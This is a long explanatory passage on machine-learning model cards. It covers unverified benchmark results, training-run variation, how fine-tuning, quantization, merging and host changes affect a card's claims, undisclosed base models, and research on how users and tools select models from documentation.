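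Most published results have not been independently checked. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When they grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length.

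Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold. These groups are a tiny part of the collection, and the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so the finding doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong. The organisations may also have used different settings or software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, note that different testing programs can give different scores for nominally the same test.

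### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a correct score on a large test may not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but work in different ways.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they remain infectious. Suppose the early data gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day. That data can't distinguish β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 from β = 0.4 and *D* = 5, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

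Neural networks have far more values to set, so they can fit the same data in many more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All 50 had an accuracy close to 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

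On average, two of these copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. A publisher could give every copy the same card, yet a user who replaced one copy with another would see many of the labels change.

The researchers found similar variation in models for practical use. They trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the fine-tuning. The versions differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The results were less clear for a model that identifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type, but chance could explain most of the variation for the others.

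They also fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions had nearly equal test scores, from 0.87 to 0.90, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If Hugging Face retrained its film-review classifier and it again scored 91.3 per cent, the new model might treat France and Afghanistan quite differently from the old one.

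Underspecification differs from ordinary distribution shift. If the shift alone caused the failures, identically trained models should all fail in much the same way, and a publisher could warn users once. With underspecification, those models can fail differently, so someone has to test the particular weights that the user will download. Under the limit above, two models with the same test score can fall anywhere within the range that the distance allows.

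Similarly, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that equally good medical models can give the same patient conflicting predictions. Larger, more accurate models had fewer such conflicts, as did groups of models that give no answer when their members disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' results also suggest that increasing model size reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Two copies of a larger image classifier disagreed on only 6.4 per cent of ordinary test images, but on 25 per cent of ObjectNet images.

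Random variation also makes it harder to compare two cards. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to examine how much stronger the evidence that one model beats another must be once differences between random seeds are included. Ganesh and colleagues, cited in *Same Model, Different People*, found that measures of group fairness also varied substantially from one training run to the next.

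The variation matters most to people who repeat a publisher's training instead of downloading the trained model. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large many times to detect false answers, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did hardly better than guessing. If a fifth of the runs scored 0.5, the average would be about 0.88, even though almost no single run would score that.

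Choi and colleagues also looked at the cards of 300 popular fine-tuned language models. Only three reported results from more than one training run, and none stated how often runs failed. Two cards described the released model as the best of three runs. A user who repeated the training once would, on average, get a worse score than the one on those cards.

Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that would list the required score, the number of runs (including any the publisher threw away), the number that failed and an upper limit on the true failure rate. They ran each of their own training set-ups 59 times, the fewest runs that can show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, provided none of them fails. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. Few hobbyists will train a model 59 times,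 but they could still report how many times they trained it.

### Checking the claims in a card

Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes model cards as an overview from the author's perspective. Independent evaluation adds another perspective. Other people can repeat the publisher's test to confirm the score and find missing settings, as happened with the embedding models. They can also test the model on new data to see how close it comes to the published score, which is usually more useful to the firm.

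Hugging Face made it easier to publish such results in February 2026, when it launched Community Evals (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). Benchmarks can now collect scores automatically from models' pages, including scores proposed by people other than the publisher. But according to a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, publishers can close these proposals or hide results on their own pages. Users therefore can't assume that nobody found bad results just because a page shows none.

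A publisher can also include executable tests with a model, like those the BioImage Model Zoo and Kipoi run to compare a model's outputs with expected ones. If people supplied the expected labels, such tests could measure accuracy as well as reproducibility. For the film-review classifier, a publisher could include 200 labelled sentences and some pairs of sentences that differ only in the country they name. D'Amour and colleagues call tests that use such pairs contrastive evaluations.

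Executable tests run on the user's own computer, so they would show the firm whether it had downloaded the right weights, prepared the text properly and read the two labels in the right order. But they cover only the inputs in the file. The publisher chooses those inputs and could have trained the model on them, so the firm should also test the model on some of its own messages.

Signed results, such as those behind Hugging Face's "verified" badge, are meant to show that a publisher did not invent or alter a score. *Laminator* (2024) proposes using secure hardware to produce them. Such hardware generally runs the test in a protected part of the processor and signs a record that links the score to the exact model and data. The proposal covers accuracy, fairness, and robustness to inputs altered to fool the model.

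Some publishers don't want to reveal their weights. *Compliance Cards* (2024) discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a publisher prove cryptographically that a model is accurate or fair without giving anyone access to it. It warns that these proofs may be slow.

A valid signature or proof shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. The signature could be valid even if the model found the answers in SWE-Bench-Pro's files, or if the score came from the best of three training runs.

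## What happens to the card when a model is changed

A model card describes one set of weights, but users often fine-tune the model, which produces a different set. Varshney and colleagues wrote in 2019 that model cards do not capture how a model's performance, suitability or safety may change under fine-tuning. They added that cards have no expiry date, although the world in which people use the model keeps changing.

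According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further pretraining for 16 per cent and quantized copies for 4 per cent. Anyone who publishes such a model has to work out which statements in the original card still hold.

| Change | What may carry over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Origin, original training data, most of the architecture | Accuracy, results by group, safety behaviour, languages, decision threshold |
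| Compression | Origin, training data, intended task, usually the architecture | The same results, especially on difficult tasks |
| Merging | Origin of each parent, architecture if the parents share one | All results, including any that the parents had in common |
| Update or change of host | Whatever the host confirms it has not changed | Scores and safety behaviour on that service |

The model's origin and architecture are facts about how people built it, while a score is a measurement of particular weights and software.

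### Fine-tuning

A neural network uses largely the same weights for every input, so training on one kind of text can alter its answers on another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, on 1,000 samples of computer code and had it continue passages from Wikipedia in five languages. When the model had gone through the code only once, a statistical test could distinguish its continuations from the original model's more than half the time.

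The difference the test detected is not necessarily a decline, but it is a good reason to retest the model on subjects and languages that the new training data did not cover.

Varshney and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning may also amplify a model's biases. So the small firm can't assume that its second candidate, *my-sentiment-model*, handles country names any better than the film-review classifier it came from.

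### From parent to child on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined what happens to documentation as models pass from one publisher to the next. In 2025 they collected the metadata of 1.86 million models, along with every available card, and linked each model to any base model listed in its tags, forming family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations, and a few models in other trees are almost 40 generations from their original ancestor.

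On average, a derivative model's card was roughly half as long as its parent's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivative models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated".

The drop in length probably overstates the loss. A popular base model with a long card is counted in the average once for every child, and a child's card can reasonably be short if it links to the parent's. Laufer and colleagues also measured the cards' text without checking its accuracy.

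The metadata also changed, with parent and child having different task tags in 23 per cent of cases and different licences in about 15 per cent. If the task has changed, the parent's statement of intended use no longer applies. Derivative models also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes strongly favoured English. A publisher who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English out of caution. The model may still handle French, but the parent's French results are no longer good evidence that it does. Copying the parent's full list would be riskier, because users would take it as a claim about the new weights.

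The study covers only relationships that publishers declared. Changes to Hugging Face's forms and automatically generated text may explain some of the trends.

### Compression

Quantization barely changes a model's weights. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a 4-bit quantized copy of the language model Mistral 7B with the original. On a measure where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

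Small differences can still matter in a long calculation. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower than the thirteen 16-bit ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9.0 points lower on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. A publisher who checked a compressed copy only with an easy test could have missed the drop.

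These results don't isolate the effect of compression, because the hosts also use different hardware and software, and OpenAI originally released most of this model's weights in a 4-bit format. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a nine-point difference is fewer than three problems per attempt. The MATH-500 result is more reliable, with a difference of about 27 problems out of 500.

### Merging

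People merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. The merged model can behave quite differently from its parent models. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and returns *b* × *a* × *x* for an input *x*. If both weights are 1 in one parent and −1 in the other, both parents return *x*. Averaging the parents makes both weights 0, so the merged model returns 0 for every input.

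Real merges are rarely this destructive, because the parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base model and have nearly the same weights. But there is no general formula for predicting a merged model's accuracy from its parents' scores. Varshney and colleagues noted this in 2019, and Chae and colleagues call for new safety tests after every merge.

It is easier to recover the recipe. If *y* stands for the merged weights, *x*₀ for the shared base and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the parents, then

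*y* − *x*₀ ≈ *β*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *β*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

where each *β* is a parent's share. Subtracting the base leaves only what each parent learned in fine-tuning, which differs enough for the shares to be worked out by least squares. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir came within 0.011 of the stated shares. A user could check a card's list of ingredients this way, but would still have to test how the mixture handles a complaint.

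### Models behind an interface

Many users send requests to a company that hosts the model instead of downloading the weights. The company can change the model without telling them, and the name may stay the same, as with the two versions of the toxicity classifier.

*Model Equality Testing* describes a way to check. The user sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, several times each, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers match. The test then calculates

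average match within the trusted answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two

If the models are the same, the result should be close to zero. If the three averages are 20, 22 and 15, the result is 12. The user then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a result that large.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied this test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. At the 5 per cent significance level they used, only one or two would be expected to differ by chance.

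A difference doesn't prove that a host has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own settings, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* (2026) finds that a host's standing instructions to the model can cause tests of this kind to flag an honest company.

Even the software that runs the weights can change a model's results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six programs, keeping the weights, settings and hardware the same. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with Hugging Face's Transformers and 61.9 per cent with a program called Ollama. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get round its safety training also varied by 8.9 points. This model was the worst case, and for three of the five models the mathematics scores differed by less than half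 a point.

Some changes happen while a service is running. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a short prompt every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word-piece of the reply. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of the services. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of these changes may have made no practical difference. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

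*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An accurate card for the model's weights would not have warned users, because the faults were in the infrastructure.

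The largest gaps come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. The check is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution but not proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. A clinic that used a reseller and relied on Google's published results would have been badly misled, whether or not the model had been substituted.

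### Missing and false base models

Users of a derivative model can look up the parent's card only if they know which model the parent is. Hugging Face doesn't verify the base-model field. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent, so the figure doesn't show how many have an undisclosed one.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40 per cent of the publishers and 45 per cent of the users. Only 28 per cent of publishers and 31 per cent of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. To verify a base model, 40 per cent of users relied on tags and cards, while 15 per cent inspected the weights or did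 some other manual audit. Only about one in fourteen invited publishers and one in nineteen invited users replied, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

Some declarations are false. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers claim to have trained a model from scratch when they have adapted a public one. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the case of Llama3-V, which others showed in 2024 to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

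Other cases remain disputed. In 2025 an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Whether it did matters to users as well as to Alibaba, because the known faults of an original model are the first things to test for in a model derived from it.

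Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, automates such comparisons from a small sample of the weights. In a test on 15 models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. With so few pairings, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3 per cent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a similar test and warns that the test can't show which of two related models came first.

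### Recording ancestry

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has a section on ancestry. The publisher would name the base model and its exact version, and describe any further pretraining, merging or change of architecture. A separate part covers models that influenced the new one without contributing weights, for example by generating training examples or scoring its answers during training. The publisher would also state what these models influenced, such as reasoning, style or the tendency to refuse requests, and estimate how much of the data came from each source.

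The template also includes a notice to anyone who modifies the model. It states that the safety results apply only to this release, and that whoever publishes a derivative must update or replace the card.

All of this depends on the publisher's honesty and knowledge. Comparing weights may expose a hidden base model, but it will not detect undisclosed training on another model's answers, because that training copies behaviour and not weights. Chae and colleagues suggest signing cards cryptographically and using software that passes ancestry records on to derivatives. A signature would identify who made a statement but would not reveal what they left out.

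Suppose the small firm saves time by having a chatbot label its training messages. If the chatbot mistakes "Third kettle this year, fantastic" for praise, the firm's classifier will probably learn to do the same. Other people could identify the film-review classifier as the parent from the new classifier's weights, but they would have to rely on the firm to disclose that it had used a chatbot.

### What the firm must test again

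After fine-tuning the film-review classifier on its own messages, the firm can copy the architecture, maximum input length and origin from Hugging Face's card. It can't copy the accuracy of 91.3 per cent. Its own card needs new results for:

- messages the firm kept out of training, with the four counts of right and wrong labels at the threshold it will use
- pairs of messages that differ only in a country's name, including the original film sentence
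- groups of customers who may write differently, such as people with English as a second language
- reports of dangerous faults, which the firm should collect specially
- Dutch messages, if it intends to accept them
- the compressed copy, if that is what staff will actually run

The firm should also compare the old and new models message by message. Suppose the old model is right on 340 of 400 messages and the new one on 360. Accuracy has risen from 85 to 90 per cent, but the new model might have corrected 35 mistakes and made 15 new ones. If several of the new mistakes involve reports of smoking kettles, the firm should keep the old model for now.

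In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) ran exploratory tests on several versions of language models and found that targeted tests can uncover declines that an overall score misses. They propose that companies block an update until it passes such tests. The firm can do this easily while the weights are on its own computer. If it rented the classifier from a host that updates without notice, it could only repeat the tests on a schedule and discover any decline after the update.

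The firm can make up for the missing expiry date in its own card, which could give the date of the last test and list the events that require another test, such as a new product range, a new country or a new version of the software that runs the model.

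## How users choose a model from its documentation

From interviews with 12 Hugging Face engineers, Jiang and colleagues identified four stages in reusing a model: deciding whether to reuse one at all (reusability assessment), choosing which one to try (model selection), checking whether it works on the user's own data (downstream evaluation) and working out whether the user can run it (deployment). Engineers may go back a stage, for instance when a promising model fails downstream evaluation.

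### From the task to a working model

In the reusability assessment, engineers list the inputs the model will receive, the outputs it should return, how fast it must be, how large it can be, and which licences they can accept. They then judge whether any existing model is likely to meet these requirements. Nearly all of this information comes from their own project. The small firm, for example, needs a model that takes short English messages, returns one of two labels and runs on an ordinary computer.

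A model card should help most when engineers are comparing models they haven't run. They need to know each model's intended use, training data and test results. Some of the 12 engineers chose language models by checking that the training data was in the right language. But most also relied on popularity, which they took as a sign that other people trusted the model. They commonly chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta because they expected those companies to have cleaned their data carefully.

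Popularity is weak evidence that a model suits a particular job. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared downloads and likes for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Downloads also include automatic retrievals by software. In 2022 the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, SpanBERT-large-cased, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

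A well-known name is better evidence if it is genuine, but Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of the site's 6,243 organisations had verified their identity.

For the downstream evaluation, engineers need the preprocessing steps, training settings and fine-tuning instructions. Eleven of the 12 engineers had found inadequate or inconsistent documentation and relied on trial runs instead. One engineer would not use an unusual architecture even if its published score was higher.

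A trial on a developer's computer may not show what deployment will require, such as how much memory the model needs and how much it will cost to run on a rented server. One engineer found the instructions for running a model on several graphics processors unclear. Another said most models came in formats that were hard to use on phones.

### The difficulties they reported

Ten of the 12 engineers mentioned missing details, such as the training data, the licence or how robust the model was. Nine mentioned gaps between claimed and actual performance. Two of them had sometimes been unable to reproduce published results, despite following the publisher's steps with the same model and data, and even the same hardware. Three mentioned security and privacy, one of whom could not try models through Hugging Face's hosted service because the data was too sensitive to send.

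These counts come from experienced publishers, so they don't show how common each problem is among users in general. Jiang and colleagues contacted the 50 most prolific publishers among Hugging Face's paying users and the 50 most prolific among the rest. Twelve agreed to take part, which is 12 per cent, although the paper reports a response rate of 24 per cent. They had published between 4 and 2,500 models each, and all but one worked with language models. All rated their skill in deep learning as intermediate or expert. Only one mentioned that newcomers struggle to know what a model is for, as might be expected when none of them were newcomers.

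*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a literature review, compared qualitative claims about model reuse with measurements of Hugging Face and confirmed several of them.

### What other users ask

Beginners are much better represented on Hugging Face's forums. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) analysed 455 of the 11,175 discussions users started between July 2020 and June 2023. The largest group of problems, 14.4 per cent, was about using and understanding models. Another 6.9 per cent came from people who could not understand a model's output.

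In the beginners' section, 10.9 per cent of problems were requests for a complete solution to a specific task, about twice the share in the intermediate section. One person asked whether there was a good model for answering questions with yes or no. This person didn't know which model cards to open, so a better card for any one model would not have helped.

Users who find a card and have a question about it may struggle to reach its publisher. Only 3.1 per cent of the usernames that had published models also appeared on the forums. The study is biased towards problems, since people mostly post when something has gone wrong, and it can't show how many users choose a model without trouble.

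Ajibode and colleagues asked users what they consider critical when choosing a model. Model size came first, at 40.3 per cent, followed by documentation at 37.5 per cent and the licence at 34.7 per cent. Only 13.9 per cent considered download figures critical, 12.5 per cent a known organisation and 8.3 per cent likes.

These answers seem to conflict with the interviews, in which popularity was so important. The two studies questioned different people several years apart, and respondents may also have rated what they think ought to matter. But both accounts could be true of the same person, since a user might sort the search results by downloads and then choose among the first five models by carefully reading their cards.

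For its 2022 *User Studies*, Hugging Face asked eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, about reading and writing model cards. Three wanted to know the model's task or domain. Others asked for the training data, sample code, biases and limitations, or the licence. The respondents had the most difficulty writing the sections on uses and on limitations and risks, which are among the most useful to someone choosing a model.

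Hugging Face began suggesting text for the model card section on bias, risks and limitations, based on wording from popular cards for the same type of model. The suggestions give a hobbyist writing a card somewhere to start, but they have the same weakness as the BioImage Model Zoo's default warnings.

### Do better cards lead to better choices?

Researchers have measured three effects of documentation: whether readers can say what the model does (comprehension), whether they are willing to rely on it (trust), and whether they pick the model that works best for their job (correct selection). A reader may understand a card perfectly and still choose badly if the publisher never tested the model on data like the reader's.

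In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood the card for the film-review classifier, the firm's first candidate. After consulting ten experts, they interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in the subject. Half of the analysts rarely or never wrote code. Each analyst explored the standard card while thinking aloud, then watched a demonstration of an interactive version and explored that. The interactive card had a short summary in plainer language, charts of performance by group, warnings about groups with few examples, and a box for trying out sentences.

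Almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain, from the standard card alone, what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not say what labels it would return. One thought the model was SST-2, the dataset of film reviews. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer. The analysts had trouble partly because they had to combine information from two cards, one for the original DistilBERT and one for the fine-tuned version.

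Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use one in their daily work. These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether the analysts could choose the right model. It also had no control group. Every analyst saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model before using the interactive one. A static card with the same summary might have done nearly as well, and Crisan and colleagues point out that publishers could add many of the improvements to ordinary cards.

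Other readers have been less enthusiastic about interactive cards. Hugging Face showed its eight respondents an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, a co-author of the study, and most found it overwhelming. Several suggested offering it to advanced readers in addition to a basic card.

The analysts' comments also suggest how people read cards. One would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds of searching for an answer. Another expected to have six or seven cards open at once and to use them mainly to rule models out. A third agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone would know what they were. Publishers could help all three by putting the task and the main exclusions in the first few lines.

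*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI use with a longer report. The researchers collected 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and members of the public, who had to write an email recommending or rejecting a system. On average, people with the card took less time and wrote higher-rated emails, although some found the card too simple for complex decisions. The ratings don't measure whether people made the right choice, because a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong system.

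Explanations can increase people's trust in a model without improving their decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations of a model's individual recommendations were more likely to accept those recommendations, even when they were wrong, and their final decisions were no more accurate. A fluent model card could have a similar effect on someone who can't check its claims, although the experiment tested explanations of individual recommendations rather than model cards.

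Researchers could also test directly whether users choose the right model. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants choose between image classifiers, using images selected so that only people who understand the explanations can choose correctly. For model cards, a researcher could run several classifiers on a firm's messages, withhold the results from participants, and see whether people given better cards more often choose the classifier that performed best.

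### Tools that match cards to a request

Hugging Face's search filters use only metadata, but some newer tools also use the text of the cards. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *PTMPicker*, describe one that works in five steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, extracts details from each card. Together with the site's tags, they fill a template of 33 fields, including function, input format, licence and biases.
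2. The developer describes the model they want by filling in the same template.
3. The software measures how similar the two descriptions are in fields such as function and input format.
4. GPT-4 checks constraints such as licence, hardware and size. For example, if a developer needs a licence compatible with MIT, it should accept Apache 2.0.
5. The software removes models that fail a constraint or have a low similarity score, and returns the ten highest-scoring models that remain.

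For the third step, Liu and colleagues name BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores the words two texts share. They say the step uses "embedding similarity", but that term normally means comparing the meanings of texts. With BM25 alone, a request for "unhappy clients" would not match a card about "dissatisfied customers".

The researchers collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face, but more than half had no card or an empty one. They dropped these, along with every model that had fewer than 2,000 downloads in the previous month, leaving 5,069. They had no real requests from developers, so they had GPT-4 invent some by altering the details of real models. For example, it turned a model for recognising Mongolian speech into a request for one that produces Mongolian speech.

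Two authors then judged the tool's suggestions for 100 invented requests. For 85 of them, the top ten suggestions included a suitable model, but in 11 of these cases the best match met only part of the request. For example, one request was for a model that could detect objects in video and trace their outlines, and the best match detected forklifts and people but did not trace their outlines. The other 74 requests had a full match, which was the first suggestion for 59 of them.

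The judges compared descriptions with requests and did not run the models. The results therefore show that the tool can find a card that fits a request, but not that the model will work on the developer's data.

### When a card omits a field

PTMPicker's list of candidates excluded models with empty cards, so the firm's second candidate, *my-sentiment-model*, would have been left out however good it was. If a card has text but doesn't mention a constraint such as the licence, the tool has to treat the omission as a pass, a failure or an unknown, and Liu and colleagues give no clear rule for this.

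Vague text causes similar trouble. In one of the 15 unsuccessful requests, the developer supposedly needed a model fine-tuned on a dataset called Hercules v3. The highest-scoring cards had only general descriptions, such as "fine-tuned for various tasks". One of those models might have been trained on Hercules v3, but the tool could not determine that from the cards.

The treatment of blanks can decide which model comes first. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, rank models by a weighted sum:

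score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + …

Each *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model meets one requirement, and each *w* is that requirement's weight. Suppose the firm gives the task a weight of 0.4, the licence 0.2 and experience with informal messages 0.4. Two models match the task and licence perfectly. The first model's publisher states that its training data was mostly formal, so the model scores 0.2 on the last requirement. The second model's publisher does not describe the training data.

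| Treatment of the blank | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Ignore it and rescale the other weights | 0.68 | 1.00 |

If model-selection software ignores blank fields in a model card, a publisher can gain by leaving out information. Scoring blanks as 0 avoids this but may rank a good model too low. A tool could instead show the blank to users and let them decide whether to investigate. HugSelect, which breaks each score down by requirement, gives lower priority to models that it can't classify from their descriptions. *A Tool for Automatically Cataloguing and Selecting Pre-Trained Models and Datasets* (González, Cerezo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for software engineers that leaves a model out of its leaderboard if the card reports no results.

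Joonbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much the text of the cards contributes. They took 44 tasks from published research and counted how often HugSelect's ten suggestions included the model the researchers had used. The full system, which also uses comments from online discussions, succeeded for 27 tasks. It succeeded for 10 without the features extracted from the cards' text, and for 4 with metadata alone. The researchers may not have picked the best model for each task, but the drop is good evidence that the text contains information the tags lack.

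A developer may not need a special tool. In the same test, Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot from 2024, succeeded on 28 tasks, and current chatbots would probably do better. HugSelect's advantage is that it shows users where each score comes from. Ten people who tried it for ten minutes rated it useful and easy to use, but the study didn't test whether it improved their choices.

### Three cards for the firm's job

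Suppose the firm finds three new classifiers, with these invented cards:

| Model | Text of the card | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Labels English product reviews as positive or negative. We tested it on 1,000 retail reviews, half of them negative. It found 460 of the 500 negative reviews and wrongly flagged 40 of the 500 positive ones. We have not tested it on messages to companies. Licence: Apache 2.0. | Put it on the shortlist |
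| B | Detects anger in transcripts of customers' phone calls to an energy supplier. Out of scope: written messages. We tried it on 500 written complaints and it missed 210. Licence: MIT. | Reject it |
| C | Powerful customer sentiment model for complaints and feedback. 97% accuracy. Licence: MIT. | Undecided |

A keyword search for "customer complaints" would probably rank A last because its card contains neither word, but A is the only one of the three with evidence in its favour. If 5 per cent of the firm's messages are complaints and the published error rates hold, A would flag 46 of the 50 complaints in every 1,000 messages, along with 76 messages that aren't complaints. Staff could read those 122 first. The rates may not hold, because customers write differently to a company than they do in product reviews.

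The firm can reject B without downloading it, because the publisher tested B for the firm's intended use and found that it missed 42 per cent of the complaints.

C's card doesn't give the firm enough information to accept or reject the model. An accuracy of 97 per cent means little without the share of test messages that were complaints. The firm can ask the publisher for the missing details. It can also include C in the trial of A, which adds only a few minutes once staff have labelled the messages.

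For the trial, the firm should take about 2,000 recent messages at random and label them by hand. Labelling takes under six hours at ten seconds per message, and the sample should contain around 100 complaints. A sample of 200 would contain only about ten, and a model that found nine of them could have a true detection rate between 60 and 98 per cent. If the model found 90 out of 100, the margin of error would be about six points either way. If the firm plans to fine-tune a model, it needs to label a separate set of messages for training.

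The firm should also decide in advance what result is good enough, such as finding at least 90 per cent of the complaints while wrongly flagging no more than 10 per cent of the other messages. If A finds 84 of 100 complaints, C finds 91, and both stay within the limit on false alarms, only C meets the standard, so the firm has reason to choose C even though its card is worse.

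## Matching models to tasks by a statistical summary of training data

The learnware approach matches models to tasks by comparing data, whereas tools that search model cards compare descriptions. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, proposed it in 2016, and *Learnware* (Zhou and Tan, 2022) describes a fuller design. A learnware is a model together with a specification, a machine-readable record that lets a repository find the model for people who know nothing about it. Users send a similar record of their own task, and the repository returns the models with the closest records.

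The repository never receives the publisher's training data or the user's data, and users don't have to examine the models themselves. The small firm could therefore search thousands of classifiers without uploading a customer's message or reading a model card.

### Tags and statistics

The semantic part of a specification is a set of tags. An example in the Learnware package's guide describes a model that classifies tabular data, for use in education, under an MIT licence. These tags serve the same purpose as Hugging Face's metadata and are just as coarse. Two complaint classifiers can have identical tags even if one was trained on emails and the other on phone call transcripts.

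The statistical part summarises the inputs in the training data. The repository first discards models with the wrong tags and then ranks the rest by how closely their summaries match the user's.

*Learnware for CSI Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both parts to choose models for mobile-phone base stations. The models compress reports about the radio channel, and each works best in surroundings like those in its training data. Tags can record a model's architecture and input size but not these surroundings, so the paper adds a histogram of the directions in which the signal is strongest. In simulations, the system selected the right model more than 90 per cent of the time.

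### How the summary works

Most learnware research uses a summary called a reduced kernel mean embedding. The publisher's computer produces it in four steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
2. Turn each training input *x* into a curve, written *k*(*x*, ·), which gives the similarity of *x* to every possible input. With a Gaussian kernel, the curve is a bell-shaped hill centred on *x*.
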